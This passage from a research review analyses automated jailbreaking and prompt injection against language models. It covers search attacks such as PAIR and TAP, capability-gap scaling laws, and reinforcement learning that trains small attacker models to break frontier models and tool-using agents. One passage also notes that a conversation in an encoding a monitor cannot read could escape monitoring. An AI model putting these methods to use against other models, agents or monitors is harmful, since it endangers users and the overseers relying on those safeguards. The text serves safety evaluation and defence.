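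This is good evidence that revision can work better than repetition, but it may not apply to a small attacker without inside access to the target. OpenAI used an internal model without refusal training and doesn't describe it as small. The tool that connected it to the target could also return a judge's comments and token likelihoods, which users of a closed model normally don't get. Together with PAIR's results, this evidence suggests that stronger models are better at learning from failure and that a weak attacker gains more from variety.

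### How good does the judge have to be?

Many early attacks used an expensive closed model such as GPT-4 as the judge inside the loop. Panfilov and colleagues tested whether this was worthwhile by running PAIR with two small attackers (7 and 8 billion parameters) and different judges. More capable judges agreed more closely with a trusted outside judge and were better at picking the most promising prompt. This raised ASR@1, which here counts only the top-ranked prompt. ASR@25 hardly changed, and the attackers didn't write better prompts when they had a better judge.

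A judge that takes little compute is therefore enough for an attacker who wants one answer and is willing to read 25 replies. An attacker with thousands of requests needs to identify the successful replies, but can do that after the loop ends.

The judge matters more for researchers, because a false alarm becomes more likely with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, it has a 60% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 90 failed attempts. A loop that stops at the first reported success would then end without a working prompt. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but flagged 16% of the failures as successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open-weight classifier, which flagged only 7% of the failures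 but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. A miss is less damaging inside the loop because the search continues.

### What do human attackers do?

Outside the laboratory, most people still seem to attack by hand. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking deliberately protected models. A typical task is to extract a secret that the model has been told not to reveal. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

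These rates measure how often users eventually solved a challenge, but only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. In one case, a script first succeeded on its 614th query, long after most people would have given up.

Automation appears in 347 of roughly 6,600 combinations of a user and a challenge, or 5.2%. The paper describes this figure as a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another, but its own counts fit neither description. Automation's share of attempts must have been much larger, because automated sessions involved far more attempts than manual ones.

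The 22-point gap may partly reflect differences between people and challenges, so it doesn't isolate the effect of automation. People who write a script are probably more skilled and determined than those who try a few prompts and leave. They also tend to automate the harder challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is. The study's classifier relied heavily on the number of requests, so the comparison is partly between persistent users and everyone else. "Automated" covers both plain scripts and attacker models, so the study is stronger evidence that repetition helps than that any particular kind of attacker does. Successful manual attacks were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones.

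### Large reasoning models as attackers

Some recent work replaces the small attacker with a large reasoning model and drops most of the scaffolding around it. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) describes giving four such models written instructions and a harmful goal, then letting each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. It reports an overall success rate of 97.14%.

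The 97% figure counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm score. Of the benchmark's 70 requests, 68 met this test. The figure is not the rate at which a given attacker succeeds against a given target. With all four attackers counted together, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only 2.86% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. The scoring was strict, though, because the top score required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

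Hagendorff and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3, a large model without extended reasoning, as an attacker on some of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies got the top score, and the researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to high success rates. One model is weak evidence for such a general claim. Comparing this result with 97.14% is also misleading, because 4 of 900 is a share of replies, while 97.14% is a share of requests that each had hundreds of chances. Even in the main experiment, only 2.3% to 7.9% of replies got the top score, depending on the subject.

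Large reasoning models were not always good attackers. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, got a top-scoring reply from at least one of its nine targets on only 12.86% of the requests. It often announced its tactics to the target, and sometimes mixed up the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful of the four attackers at 90%, but Kritz and colleagues had been unable to use it as an attacker because, under their instructions, it treated the harmful request as addressed to itself and refused. Instructions also mattered in Hagendorff and colleagues' study. When the researchers cut the instructions down to a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers no longer seemed able to succeed. Even with full instructions, the models mostly used the kinds of persuasion that the researchers had suggested.

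## Does a weaker model make a weaker attacker?

When the attack consists of writing prompts, a weaker model is usually a weaker attacker. The main evidence comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who tested 22 attacker models against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. Success depended largely on the capability gap between the two models. Weak attackers sometimes jailbroke much stronger targets, but success rates fell steeply as the target became more capable relative to the attacker.

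A newer small model can be more capable than an older large one. In the paper's benchmark results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 2024, outscores the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023. An attacker limited to one graphics card therefore gets a stronger attacker model every year or so without buying anything.

### Putting the attackers on an equal footing

Safety-trained models often refuse to act as attackers, which hides how good they would be at it. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long multi-turn attacks, Llama-3.3-70B was one of the models that failed for this reason. The researchers chose three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters.

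Panfilov and colleagues used light fine-tuning to remove their attacker models' refusals, which changed the models' benchmark scores by only a few points. After this fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B was one of the most capable attackers in the study.

Each attacker used up to four prompt-based attacks, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It had up to 25 attempts at each request, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful attack for each pair of models. They gave every target the same written safety instructions, so that even the laxer models rarely complied with a harmful request sent directly. With 50 requests, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the pattern across hundreds of pairs is more reliable than any single pair's result.

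The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Random guessing scores about 0.10. The early open model Vicuna 7B scores about 0.20, Mistral 7B about 0.30, and the strongest attacker in the study about 0.62.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) found that an attacker's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. In the paper's first version, the rank correlation between the two was above 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings). More capable targets were harder to break. Success fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, and much faster once it was higher.

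Some of the weak models' failures were formatting errors that had little to do with persuasion. The attacks require the attacker model to write its prompts in a fixed format, and the study counted an attempt as a failure when the model got the format wrong. Someone who built a tool around one particular small model could probably fix some of these errors, so the study may slightly underrate the weakest attackers.

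*Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* is the closest thing to a replication. Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025) ran more than 6,000 multi-turn exchanges between models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, and found that the replies became more harmful as the attacker got larger relative to the target. They compared models by parameter count, a cruder measure of capability than benchmark scores, but found the same trend.

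### What makes a good attacker?

An attacker's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro predicted its success better than its scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. They argue that developers who test new models mainly for dangerous technical knowledge are overlooking these skills.

The correlation is real, but the explanation for it is a guess. Models that do well in one subject on the exam tend to do well in the others, so scores in every subject predicted success to some degree. The researchers had only 22 attackers, which makes it hard to separate one subject's effect from another's. They also didn't measure persuasion directly.

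The findings of *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) fit the explanation, though only loosely. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1, the newest model tested, was PAP, which rewords a request using persuasion techniques and never revises the prompt. TAP, which revises its prompts repeatedly, had about half of its successes at the first step (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). If this holds generally, an attacker that writes poor first prompts can't compensate much by revising them.

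### From benchmark scores to success rates

Panfilov and colleagues turned the pattern into a formula. It uses the logit of a probability p, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the odds. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, for example, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

It is zero when the two models have the same score and negative when the attacker is weaker. Logits stretch the ends of the scale, so that going from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for almost five times as much as going from 0.20 to 0.30. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line:

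logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The slope, k, describes how fast success changes with the gap. The constant, b, sets the success rate of an attacker that exactly matches the target, so a well-defended target should have a low b.

For the typical target, the paper gives medians of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Putting these values directly into the formula gives an equally capable attacker a success rate of only 31% of requests. This is hard to reconcile with the first version's statement that attackers are highly effective as long as they match or exceed the target's capability.

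The paper's appendix, which lists k and b for each target, points to a different reading. For Llama-3.3-70B, b is 1.23, which gives an equal attacker a success rate of 77%. For Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, b is 1.81 and the rate is 86%. The headline number makes sense if it is the gap at which half of the requests succeed, and not the b in the formula. This midpoint equals −b/k, and its median across the targets in the appendix is −0.74. The median slope is 1.45. Those are close to the −0.7 and 1.5 in the main text of the first version, which used two attacks and slightly more than 500 pairs. So the formula for a typical target is almost certainly

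logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (gap + 0.79)

The two readings lead to very different conclusions about small attackers:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | ASR if −0.79 is the midpoint | ASR if −0.79 is b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 45% | 9% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | −1.79 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | −2.23 | 8% | 1% |

In the second row, the logit of 0.62 is 0.49, and subtracting 1.39 gives a gap of −0.90. Adding 0.79 leaves −0.11, and multiplying by 1.73 gives −0.18, which is the logit of 45%.

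On the midpoint reading, the strongest attacker in the study would get harmful answers from a much more capable target on nearly half of the requests. A model at the level of Mistral 7B would succeed on about one in thirteen. Both rates are for up to 25 attempts per request, so a single prompt would succeed much less often.

The first version included one real test of the formula. The curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched results against closed reasoning models that were not used in the fitting. All of these closed models were more capable than every attacker, so the test covered only the half of the curve where the attacker is weaker, which is the half that matters for small attackers.

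Individual predictions are still rough. On average, the gap explained about 64% of the variation in success (on the logit scale) among attackers facing the same target.

### The targets that don't fit

Four early Llama models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were far harder to break than their capability would suggest. The lines fitted to their results predict that an equally capable attacker would succeed on about 2% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 14% against the Llama 3 model. Much stronger attackers also struggled. For an attacker with a score of 0.62 and a target with a score of 0.20, the typical curve predicts success on 99% of requests, but the line for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which fits the results poorly, predicts 13%.

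Panfilov and colleagues left these four models out of the general trend. They attribute the models' robustness to heavy safety training. This is encouraging for defenders, because an old and fairly weak model can apparently resist much more capable attackers.

The first version concludes that success depends on the gap rather than on the attacker's absolute strength, but its appendix suggests that both matter. An attacker as strong as its target would succeed on 39% of requests against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and on 82% against the 70-billion-parameter version. For the smaller and larger Llama 3 models, the figures are 14% and 52%. One possible reason is that an attacker only as strong as a small model writes poor prompts, and being evenly matched doesn't help it much. The single curve for a typical target averages over these differences.

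### Are capable targets really harder to break?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found almost no connection between a model's capability and its robustness to attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks that people had devised in a public competition. GPQA scores explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

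AISI's result does not necessarily contradict the scaling formula. AISI looked at frontier models, whose capabilities are fairly similar, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from tiny open models to the best closed ones. A trend that is clear over the wide range can easily disappear in the narrow one, where differences between developers' safety work matter more. AISI's attacks also came from people, so its result is not evidence against the finding that more capable models make better attackers.

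Capability alone probably doesn't protect a model. Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models weren't consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training. Anthropic's 2022 experiment with human feedback suggested the same. A more capable model may benefit more from safety training, perhaps because it better recognises disguised requests. If so, MMLU-Pro scores indicate how well a model resists attacks only to the extent that developers safety-train their stronger models at least as carefully as their weaker ones.

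Some attacks work better on more capable targets. *Safe2Harm* (2025) compared six attacks on targets with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the attacks became less successful as the targets grew, two barely changed, and the paper's own attack became more successful. AISI describes one way this can happen. If the target understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't, the attacker and the target can hold a conversation that the monitor can't follow.

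MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of attacking ability. Hagendorff and colleagues found that large reasoning models could sometimes jailbreak models of their own generation, as the formula predicts. But the success rates of their four attackers differed widely, and MMLU-Pro, which tests academic subjects, wouldn't detect habits such as Qwen3 235B's tendency to announce its tactics to the target.

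Success also depends on the attack method. In the first version of the paper, switching from Crescendo to PAIR left the slope almost unchanged but shifted the whole curve, so attackers could succeed across a wider capability gap. The constants therefore depend on the attack methods of 2023 and 2024 as well as on the models. A better method would raise the success rate of every attacker, including the small ones.

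### What happens as models improve?

A deployed model becomes easier to attack as better open-weight models come out, even if nothing about it changes. Suppose a company's model scores 0.80 and the best available attacker model scores 0.62. The formula for a typical target predicts a success rate of 45%. If someone releases an open-weight model that scores 0.75 and an attacker removes its refusals, the predicted rate rises to 70%. Panfilov and colleagues advise companies to retest their existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears, and advise developers to measure how well a new model attacks others before they release it.

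An attacker who keeps using the same model falls behind in the same way. If the company replaces its model with one that scores 0.88, the predicted success rate of the attacker with a score of 0.62 drops from 45% to 23%.

If attackers and targets improve at the same pace on the logit scale, the success rate stays the same. The long-run outcome then depends on how far open models trail closed ones and, for people with ordinary hardware, how far small open models trail. A smaller lag helps attackers unless developers also get better at safety training. In a related study, Howe and colleagues compared the effects of increasing the computing power spent on attacks and on adversarial training. Attackers gained faster for every model studied, but the researchers think larger models with this training might eventually give defenders the advantage.

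The first version of the paper also treats a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, and predicts that human attacks will become less effective as models overtake that score. With the newer constants, the human's predicted success rate is 80% against a target with the same score, 51% against one that scores 0.95 and 6% against one that scores 0.99.

There are two good reasons to doubt this forecast. First, the drop from 51% to 6% comes from a difference of four points on the exam, so a few badly written questions could change the prediction a lot. Second, the forecast depends on measuring the gap with logits. The researchers also tried other definitions, and one based on the ratio of the two raw scores fitted the existing data marginally better (an average R² of 0.66, against 0.64). By that measure, a human at 0.898 and a target at 0.99 are only about as far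 apart as two models at 0.62 and 0.68, and the predicted drop would be small. The researchers chose logits because they expected them to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models to test this on.

A person who finds a weakness with one request will also try it on the next, whereas the simulated attackers started afresh each time, as the researchers acknowledge. By the end of 2025, AISI's experts had found a jailbreak for every system they had tested, and each one worked across a wide range of harmful requests.

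Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with attackers and targets from 2026, so it isn't clear whether the constants still hold. The change most likely to make them wrong is training small models specifically to attack, a possibility Panfilov and colleagues raise. This training may make a model a much stronger attacker while hardly changing its exam score, so the formula would underestimate it. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones. But *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, describes trained attackers with only 1 billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models.

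## Can training turn a small model into a strong attacker?

In a trial-and-error attack, the attacker model's weights never change, so it learns nothing from one request that it can use on the next. Training changes the weights, so the model retains what it learns. In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained attackers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some of these models went from almost no success to succeeding most of the time against far more capable targets.

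The teams used reinforcement learning. The attacker model still writes prompts and a judge still scores the target's replies, but a success now gets a reward, usually 1, and a failure gets 0. The training program then adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts like the successful ones more likely. The target's weights don't change, and the program doesn't need access to them, so black-box access to the target is enough.

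Most of the teams used a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares prompts written for the same task. Each prompt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts for one task and only one works. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the advantage is 3.87 for the successful prompt and −0.26 for each failure. The update makes the successful prompt much more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing.

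Training also saves the attacker most of the later searching. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) work backwards from a behaviour to the prompts that could have caused it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given the behaviour is proportional to the prompt's prior plausibility multiplied by the probability that the target responds to it with the behaviour. They trained "investigator" models to generate prompts roughly in proportion to this probability. Such a model should write prompts that work, read like ordinary language and vary, because repeating one prompt would miss the other likely ones.

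The investigators got harmful replies to 100% of a subset of AdvBench, and false statements 85% of the time in a hallucination test. The AdvBench figure overstates their strength, because several open models comply with most of AdvBench without any attack.

### Why the judge has to be hard to fool

Reinforcement learning reinforces anything that earns a reward, including prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds with one prompt in 1,000, and the judge recognises every real success but also accepts 1% of the failures. Out of 100,000 prompts, the judge rewards 100 real successes and 999 failures. About 91% of the reward goes to prompts that didn't work, and training makes the attacker write more of them. These mistakes can therefore make the attacker itself worse, whereas in a search for a single prompt, each mistake affects only one request.

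Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at NVIDIA, as they report in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. In early experiments, they trained an attacker on a single goal and based its reward on one fixed detector, a program that looks for particular features in the reply. The attacks were simpler, and the attacker gamed the detector more often. In the main experiments, a large model wrote a separate scoring guide for each goal, and a judge model applied it. The researchers found no significant gaming with this setup, which they attributed to the variety of the guides and of the instructions given to the attacker.

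The attacker was Qwen3-8B. Training raised its success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goals it was trained on, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on new kinds. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on new kinds of goals.

Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. For the familiar goals, the final test used the same kind of scoring guide as the training, so an attacker that had learned to score well under such a guide would still do well. The new goals were scored by detectors that were not used in training, which makes the smaller gain more trustworthy. That gain may be too low, though, because every attacker scored zero on some of the new goals. The step that turned those goals into instructions had changed them so much that the detectors were checking for something else. The targets were also small, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, so the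 study provides little evidence about attacks on frontier models.

Padmakumar and colleagues left Qwen3-8B's safety training in place, whereas earlier researchers had avoided safety-trained attackers or removed their refusals first. The reward for successful attacks was apparently enough to overcome any tendency to refuse.

### Trained jailbreakers

The strongest jailbreak results for a trained small model come from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents* (September 2025), Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt, who had all worked on the earlier investigator study, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 48 harmful tasks. Its success rates are for a single attempt:

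| Target model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| GPT-5-main | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, after further training of the attacker | 65% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 28% |

Random variation needed 10,000 attempts per request to reach a 78% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than any of these. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement exactly, but differences in scoring can hardly explain all of it.

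A high rate on the first attempt also makes the attack harder to notice, because the provider sees few refused requests. (A safeguard classifier may still block an answer that the model itself was willing to give.)

At a 34% attack success rate, Claude Opus 4.1 looked fairly robust, but training the attacker further nearly doubled the rate. A trained attacker's success rate therefore depends partly on how long it was trained, and a developer who stops training it early will overestimate the target's safety.

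GPT-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, resisted the attacks much better than GPT-5-main, which replies directly. Reasoning may help a model detect the real purpose of a disguised request. But the two models may also differ in their safety training, so the 50-point gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

### Why prompt injection is harder to learn

The other main line of work trains small models to write prompt injections against agents, which are models that use tools such as email or online banking on someone's behalf. The judge is less of a problem here because a program can check whether the attack worked, for example by checking whether the agent sent the message the attacker wanted.

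The drawback is that successes are rarer. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) points out that many jailbreak methods try to make a model generally more willing to comply, which an attacker can measure by degrees. An injection has to make the agent call one particular tool with the right details. If the agent is inclined to obey but picks the wrong recipient, the attacker gains no more than if the agent had ignored the injection completely.

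Researchers have tried several ways to train an attacker when a defended target gives it few or no rewards. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains the attacker against a defended target and an undefended one at the same time, so that it still earns rewards from the undefended one.

Chen and colleagues instead had a second model compare each new attack with the best one so far and estimate which was more likely to work. This gives the attacker something to learn from even when both attacks fail. Their attacker had 1.5 billion parameters, the fewest in any of these studies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, it succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written template. It succeeded in 11.49% of cases against GPT-5-nano, the smallest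 version of GPT-5.

These rates mean something different from Transluce's. Chen and colleagues trained the attacker separately on each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with up to 260 queries to the target each time. Training in the main experiment therefore searched for one working attack, much as PAIR does, so the rates don't show how well the attacker would do on a case it had never seen.

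*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with using ordinary GRPO against a strong defence. The attacker copies the few prompts that happen to work so closely that it stops trying anything new, and the many failures outweigh the few successes in each update. The paper's method, also called PISmith, encourages the attacker to keep its prompts varied while successes are rare, and gives each success more weight.

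PISmith trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from a single question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it had not seen in training. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open-weight model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. PISmith's average success rate on a single attempt was 87%, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer, 16% for PAIR and 5% for ordinary GRPO. Removing PISmith's extra weight for successes lowered its rate to 57%, and removing its push for variety lowered it to 9%.

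In the same study, PISmith's success against GPT-5-nano depended heavily on what the agent had to do. It succeeded on 95% of single attempts in a benchmark that tests one decision, but on only 24% in AgentDojo, where the agent has to carry out the action correctly. Training on a wider range of tasks raised the AgentDojo rate to 52%, so an attacker's weak result may again reflect its training more than the target's resistance.

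### When every attempt fails

All of these methods need at least an occasional success, or a good guess about which failure came closest. A small untrained attacker may never succeed against the most robust models. This is called the cold-start problem, and *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives it a simple mathematical form.

GRPO learns from a group of prompts only if some succeed and some fail. If each of K prompts for a task has an independent chance s of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − s)^K and all of them succeed with probability s^K. The chance that the group is useful is therefore

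1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Chance of success per prompt | Chance that the group is useful |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 98 groups in 100 teach the attacker nothing, although each of them costs 16 queries. Giving successes more weight doesn't help if there are none to weight. So a robust target protects itself twice over: it resists the attacks, and it starves the attacker of the rewards it would need to improve. (A target that almost always gives in is just as poor a teacher, as the last row shows, but by then the attacker has little left to learn.)

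The researchers used curriculum learning, which means starting with easier problems and moving on to harder ones. They kept the tasks the same and trained one attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. The attacker must already succeed occasionally against each new target before training against it begins.

An attacker can learn from training against a target even if it rarely succeeds at first. Before its last stage of training, the attacker succeeded on 1.9% of single attempts against the final target. With ten attempts at each of 180 test cases, it broke 11 (6.1%), a rate that would be useless for an attack but gave it enough successes to learn from. Another attacker, which had skipped an intermediate target, failed on all 1,800 attempts before this stage. After training against the final target, its attack success rate within ten attempts (ASR@10) was still only 1.6%.

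The choice of the first target also matters. One attacker learned to beat a weak target and then trained against a much stronger one, where its ASR@10 was 1.4%. Another, which had started with a better-chosen target, reached 87.5% against the same strong model. Weak targets fall for crude attacks that robust models reject, so an attacker trained on a weak target can become very good at attacks that fail against stronger ones.

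### Results against GPT-5.6

Yin and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter model and training algorithm as the PISmith study. They attacked Luna and Terra, two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained against its own attacker model, GPT-Red. They ran the attacks on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in which agents shop online, manage code repositories and handle everyday errands.

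The small model scored 0% when trained directly against either target, with both PISmith and RL-Hammer. After the curriculum, its ASR@10 was 93.8% against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Its single-attempt success rates were 69.6% and 18.3%, respectively.

The averages slightly overstate the attacker's strength, because the benchmark includes the 180 code-repository cases it trained on. Against Terra, it broke 58.3% of those cases within ten attempts, compared with about 39% of the other 380, a figure calculated from the published rates. It also worked on AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, with an ASR@10 of 29.9% against Terra. Its success rate there ranged from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on tasks in a chat workspace.

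Raising Terra's reasoning effort from low to high helped only slightly, lowering ASR@10 on AgentDyn from 48.4% to 43.6%. Transluce's jailbreak tests found a large gap between GPT-5-main and GPT-5-thinking, but the results are only loosely comparable, because Transluce compared two models rather than two effort settings of one model, and spotting a hidden instruction is a different problem from recognising a harmful request.

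Sol, the flagship, is the most robust of the three models, followed by Terra and then Luna. It is also considerably more expensive to query than Terra, and the researchers couldn't afford to train against it. Instead, they took the attacker they had trained against Terra and tested it on Sol without further training. Its ASR@10 was 7.3% overall, and only about 3% on the kinds of case it hadn't trained on.

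That is a weak attack, but it may be enough for training to start. The attacker succeeded on 16.7% of the code-repository cases within ten attempts against Sol, compared with 6.1% against Terra before the last stage of training. By the curriculum's logic, training against Sol should work, but nobody has shown that it does. Sol has also done well against jailbreaks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes tests by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in which Sol withstood roughly 1,500 attacks built mostly from publicly known techniques. But those tests didn't use an attacker trained against Sol or cover injections hidden in material an agent reads.

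The attacker trained on Terra also worked against six models not used in its training. The untrained version scored 0% against five of them and 0.2% against the sixth.

| Target model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a defence against injection | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
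| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

An attacker of this kind can also remain effective against a newer version of its target. Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3%. After this training, it scored 73.9% against Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version that Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection. These results are a clear exception to Panfilov and colleagues' observation that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones, at least for injection and for successive versions of the same model.

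### An attacker that talks to an agent

Some agents deal directly with outsiders, for example when they arrange a meeting with another person's assistant. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) studies an attacker that has no tools of its own and tries to talk such an agent into using its tools in forbidden ways. They treat this as separate from both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacker addresses the target openly and has to overcome its refusals, as in a jailbreak, but the victim is the person whose data or money the agent controls, as in an injection.

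The attacker, Slingshot, started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the agent it attacked ran on the 32-billion version. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the forbidden action or leaked the protected information, which a program could check. On 41 test tasks, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 1.7% to 67.0%. The agent's refusals fell from 66.8% of attempts to 10.0%.

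The size of that jump is partly due to the choice of tasks. The researchers picked test tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded no more than 6% of the time, which guaranteed a low starting score. They had also generated the tasks by changing names, files and wording in a set of hand-written scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks. Even after training, the attacker almost never succeeded on about a fifth of the tasks. If it had succeeded 67% of the time on each one, ten attempts would have broken nearly all of them, but the ASR@10 was 80.4%.

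The attacker learned to write short, command-like messages rather than the elaborate social engineering Nellessen and Kachman had expected. Its best success rate during training was 77.4% with up to three turns of conversation and 73.1% with one, so the extra turns made little difference.

The attack worked on some other models but hardly ever on others. Slingshot succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a figure the paper's summary highlights. But the untrained attacker had already succeeded 40.7% of the time with a plain instruction and no attack strategy, so most of that success didn't come from the training. The gain against DeepSeek V3.1 was larger, from 26.1% to 57.8%. Against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot succeeded 1.0% of the time or less, slightly worse than the untrained attacker did when given instructions on how to attack. GPT-5 Nano refused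 99.0% of Slingshot's attempts.

Slingshot seems to have learned the weaknesses of one model and any others that share them. Target size doesn't explain the differences in its success rate. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the attack succeeded 45.4% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model, 19.3% against the 14-billion and 14.4% against the 72-billion, all well below its rate against the 32-billion model it was trained on.

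It also did better against Meta-SecAlign-8B than against the ordinary Llama model of the same size, by 39.2% to 11.5%. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against injections may have weakened the model's other defences. That is possible, but they ran Meta-SecAlign without the separate channel for untrusted text that its defence relies on, so the result doesn't test the defence as designed.

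### What happens to the capability gap?

Panfilov and colleagues' formula predicts jailbreak success from the gap between the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores, but Transluce's results don't fit it. Suppose the attacker scores 0.50, which is generous for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the target scores 0.80, which is probably low for the frontier models of 2025. The gap is −1.39 in log-odds, and the formula for a typical target predicts success on 26% of requests with up to 25 attempts at each. Transluce's trained attacker reached 78% to 92% on three of its five targets with one attempt.

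Under the formula, success rates of 78% to 92% correspond to an attacker about as capable as its target, or more so. For jailbreaking, training seems to have moved a small model most or all of the way up the capability scale. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so the model's exact position on that scale means little. But it is hard to doubt that training made the model a stronger attacker, because it did about three times as well as predicted with far fewer attempts.

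This doesn't refute the formula for the general-purpose models it describes, which had no training in attack. Panfilov and colleagues had raised the possibility that specially trained attackers would do better. Training could even lower an attacker's exam score, since the model no longer has to be good at anything but attacking.

In *Climbing the Hill*, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's injection success rate against Luna from 0% to 93.8%. The model stayed the same size, so at least for injection, neither size nor original ability sets a firm limit on how well a model can attack. Comparing the same model before and after training is cleaner than comparing different models, but the result can't test the formula directly because the formula was fitted to jailbreaks.

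The target's strength still matters a lot. The attacker trained on Terra did much better against Luna than against Terra, and worst against Sol, which it never trained on. In the jailbreak tests, GPT-5-thinking and Claude Opus 4.1 resisted attacks far better than the other three targets.

Nobody has yet established how much an attacker's initial ability matters after training. PISmith predicts that its method would work better with a more capable attacker but leaves the question to future work. Comparing the published attackers with 1.5, 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters doesn't answer it, because they differ in their targets, tasks and training. If stronger models also gain more from training, the capability gap will still matter, though every attacker will be stronger than it was before training.

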